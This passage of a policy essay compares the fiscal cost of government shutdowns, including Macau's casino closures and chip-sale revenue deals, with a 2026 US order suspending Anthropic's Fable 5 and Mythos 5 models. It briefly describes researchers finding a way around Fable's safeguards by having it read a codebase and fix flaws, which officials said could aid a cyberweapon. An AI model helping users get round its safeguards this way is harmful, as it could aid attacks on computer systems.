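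The closures cost fairly little. Gambling taxes averaged about 0.3 billion patacas a day in 2019, so 27 days at that rate come to about 8 billion. The much larger loss came from travel restrictions, which kept most visitors away for three years. Macau collected about 83 billion patacas in gambling taxes from 2020 to 2022. Three years at the 2019 level would have brought in 339 billion, so the shortfall was about 256 billion patacas, or $32 billion.

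Macau covered the lost revenue from savings. Before the pandemic, its fiscal reserve held around 580 billion patacas, more than four years of public revenue. The government drew on it to maintain public services and give residents spending money. The reserve still held more than 550 billion at the end of 2022, helped by investment returns and by pre-pandemic surpluses that were added later. Having the reserve mattered more than whether the product could be sold later, and an oil exporter with a similar fund could also stop production for several years.

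The casino companies lost billions of dollars, and the government did not compensate them. It also pressed them to keep their local staff. They had a good reason not to sue, because their concessions, the permits to run casinos, were due to expire in 2022, and a company asking for a new permit is in a weak position to demand money from the government that issues it. The government extended the concessions to the end of that year and then invited bids for new ones. All six companies won ten-year concessions, and together they promised to invest about 119 billion patacas, mostly in attractions other than gambling. AI companies don't generally need such a permit, so a government that halted AI could not discourage their claims in the same way.

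Gamblers came back to Macau once they could travel. Casino revenue reached 63 percent of its 2019 level in 2023, 78 percent in 2024 and about 85 percent in 2025. Part of the remaining gap comes from China's campaign against the agents who used to bring in rich gamblers and lend them money. Macau had a great advantage over an AI company because it is the only place in China where casinos are legal, so competitors on the mainland could not win its customers while it was closed. Its equipment, such as roulette tables, also doesn't become obsolete in two years.

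### The recall of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two models built on the same underlying system. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners for defending computer systems. Three days later, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

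Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it could not reliably check its users' nationality. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company's other models stayed available. This makes the episode a recall, the mildest of the four kinds of withdrawal.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the government probably used a procedure it had already used to block sales of advanced chips to China. The Commerce Department can send a company a letter that immediately requires it to have a license for certain exports, with no public consultation. Harvard Law Review later confirmed that the order took this form from the text of the letter, which Bloomberg had published. The government had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model, and it was unclear whether it could, because a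 foreign customer who uses a model on an American server receives only the model's answers.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing, had found a way around Fable's safeguards. The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the problem was. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, gave the government's side. In Rozenshtein's summary, the government asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, Anthropic refused, and officials reluctantly turned to export controls. Sacks said the weakness could make a cyberweapon work.

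Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the danger and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. The method it knew of amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company argued that such a narrow problem didn't justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that applying the same standard elsewhere would stop nearly all new releases by the leading developers. It did not object to the government having the power to block unsafe models, but wanted a law with clear and fair procedures.

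Anthropic's later tests supported part of this account. The company reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same software flaws. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but government researchers who examined its old and new safeguards agreed that both were extremely strong.

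The government began easing the order on June 26, when it let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on Fable on June 30, and access returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported method more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocked more harmless requests than before. The company promised the government earlier access to new models, staff for joint research and computing power for testing.

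### What foreign users lost

Foreign customers had the least influence over the outcome. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) points out that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access to Anthropic's models without warning or any contractual remedy. Some companies had already built the models into their daily work, and that work stopped partway through. Their plans for a supplier's failure didn't help much, because Anthropic had not failed and could not legally restore the service.

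One customer, Legion LegalTech, sued, arguing that the government had no authority for the order and that losing the models was threatening its business (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). Access returned eight days after the company sued.

The lasting effect on foreign sales is hard to measure. Fortune (2026) suggested that customers abroad might drift toward domestic models, but noted that Europe had no real equivalent. CEPA, a think tank concerned with Europe and the United States, wrote that European and Asian customers were already looking for more reliable suppliers. But Nolan reports that Anthropic's revenue rose to $17 billion in the quarter after the recall. Growth slowed, and the recall may have contributed, but any loss of customers was too small to reduce total sales.

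Woodward and Rogoyski describe how American companies could lose sales years after the recall, and the US Treasury some of the tax, if other countries respond by paying for their own AI. The United States used to degrade the civilian signal of GPS, its satellite navigation system, and kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis after it stopped doing so in 2000. Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems. Building a competitive AI model is much harder for most countries than buying one, though, and they think only a handful could do it.

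### Whether the order could have lasted

Michael Aaron Cody argues in *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026) that the order was hard to sustain because customers could get similar capabilities elsewhere. GPT-5.5 stayed on sale throughout. In tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, it had completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. The attack would take an expert about 20 hours, and an earlier Mythos model had succeeded more often. In Cody's view, the recall gave OpenAI an advantage and took a useful tool away from people defending American networks, with little gain in security.

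This argument about the order's benefits is persuasive, because withdrawing one product achieves little if customers can buy much the same thing from a competitor. The availability of substitutes also helps explain why the recall cost the economy so little. A halt would have closed Anthropic's competitors too, which would have removed more of the danger but left customers with no alternative supplier.

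Enforcement was easy in Fable's case because the model's weights stayed on servers that Anthropic controlled, and the company switched off access worldwide within hours. A second version of the argument therefore fits the case less well. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only when officials can track physical goods, and Graylin and Rosenwasser argue more generally that such controls can't stop advanced AI from spreading. That may be true of models whose weights anyone can download.

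It is also unclear whether the order ended because it was unsustainable. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the government kept it in place until Anthropic changed its safeguards and promised closer cooperation, and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the outcome as the product of two weeks' joint work. Officials may have lifted the order because they got what they wanted. Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) notes that the two sides settled through private letters and published no standard for what had triggered or ended the recall. Investors therefore can't tell how long the next one might last, and may demand a higher return for the risk.

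### What the recall cost, and whether tax mattered

Anthropic has not published a figure for the revenue it lost because of the June recall. In its share prospectus, the document a company must give investors before selling stock to the public, it warns of "material revenue losses". According to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), however, that phrase refers to February, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models and the Pentagon labeled it a security risk. About the June recall, the company warns that similar orders could follow and could harm its reputation with customers, employees and investors.

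The loss was probably small. The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5* reports that Anthropic's revenue was running at $47 billion a year in May, or about $2.3 billion every 18 days. If the two new models would have supplied a tenth of that, the loss was about $230 million. That may be too high, because subscribers were not due to pay extra for Fable until after June 22, more than halfway through the recall, and many customers could use Anthropic's older models instead.

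Sales of $230 million would leave a profit of about $69 million at the 30 percent margin Epoch AI estimated for GPT-5. Federal corporate tax on that profit would be less than $15 million, even if Anthropic had no earlier losses to deduct. The US government collects that much in about a minute and a half. Competitors that gained customers during the recall would have paid some of that tax anyway.

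Nothing in the public accounts suggests that tax revenue was a factor in the decision. Rasser, who describes Amazon's chief executive taking the security findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, does not mention lost taxes. Members of Congress raised other economic objections. Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) asked what the order meant for American competitiveness, and Office of Sen. Schiff's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) requested clear standards that would preserve the incentive to build American models. Rozenshtein thought the government wanted a quick settlement because a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry.

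Confidence can affect public revenue through share prices. Anthropic was preparing to sell stock to the public at the time and had been valued at $965 billion in May. Because of the ban, FutureSearch, a forecasting publisher, lowered its estimate of the chance of a sale by May 21, 2027 from about 88 to 78 percent, but it hardly changed its estimate of the company's value. A delay would postpone some taxes on employees' shares and investors' gains. Relative to budget size, this would affect California, where Anthropic is based, more than the federal government, but California had no part in the decision. The officials who ordered the recall were responsible for national security, and the cost to their own budget was too small for them to notice.

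### A share of chip sales to China

The United States negotiated a share of the revenue when it relaxed its limits on selling AI chips to China. In April 2025 the government began requiring licenses for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits, which effectively stopped its sale. In July the government decided to allow sales again. In August, Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from the chips they were allowed to sell to China. Trump said he had first asked for 20 percent.

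In December 2025, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, a much more powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers in return for a 25 percent share of the sales. Rules issued in January 2026 required case-by-case approval and outside testing, and capped shipments to China at half the number of chips sold to American customers. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and a federal law forbids charging for export licenses. The government therefore collects its share as a 25 percent import tariff when the chips, which are made in Taiwan, pass through the United States on their way to China.

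This gives the government a much larger share of each sale than ordinary corporate tax does. Suppose Nvidia makes a profit of $60 on every $100 of chips and pays the full 21 percent tax. The treasury receives $12.60 without the tariff. With the tariff, it collects $25 at the border plus 21 percent of the remaining $35 profit, or about $32 in total. If officials stop the sales, they give up more than two and a half times as much revenue as they would without the tariff.

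The total is still a tiny share of federal revenue. Nvidia sold about $17 billion of products to China in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. A quarter of that is a little over $4 billion, or less than 0.1 percent of federal revenue. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has estimated the potential Chinese market at $50 billion a year. A quarter of that would be $12.5 billion, or about 0.25 percent.

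Early receipts were far smaller. H20 sales were about $50 million in the three months to October 2025, so 15 percent would have been about $7.5 million. In late February 2026, Nvidia had yet to record any revenue from selling H200s to China. Beijing had discouraged companies from buying them, partly to help Chinese chip makers, so the US government's share of the sales depended on Chinese policy too.

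Nvidia had lobbied hard for permission to sell chips to China, and supporters of the sales argued that they would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. A need for money was not Washington's reason for allowing the sales, but the payment to the government gave the president something to show for a decision that many in Congress opposed on security grounds. Money from an industry can influence a government's decision even when the government doesn't depend on it. It may be enough that officials can see the payment and take credit for it. The recall of Fable and Mythos put no such payment at risk.

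### The limits of four cases

These four cases are too few to separate the effects of storage, ownership and dependence on revenue, and they aren't a random sample. The selection is also biased because it leaves out governments that wanted to stop an industry but couldn't afford to. The Netherlands was partly such a government between 2013 and 2018, and we know about its reluctance only because it eventually closed the Groningen gas field and parliament investigated.

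The reasons for stopping also differ from those a government might have for halting AI. Earthquakes had cracked people's walls in Groningen, and a virus was spreading when Macau closed its casinos, so voters could see why they were losing money. In Panama, a court made the decision and left the finance ministry to handle the consequences. A government that halted AI to prevent a disaster that had not yet happened would have to ask people to accept a guaranteed loss for a benefit they might never see.

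Fable 5 had been on sale for three days when the government ordered its recall, so few hospitals or banks could have come to depend on it, and its predecessors were still running. The nearest oil equivalent would be closing one new well in a large field. The recall shows that a government can remove a hosted model quickly, which some people had doubted, but it provides almost no evidence about the fiscal cost of a halt.

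Of the four governments, only Macau's got most of its revenue from the industry it stopped. It had very large savings and expected the casinos to reopen. None of the four had to permanently give up its main source of income without savings to fall back on.
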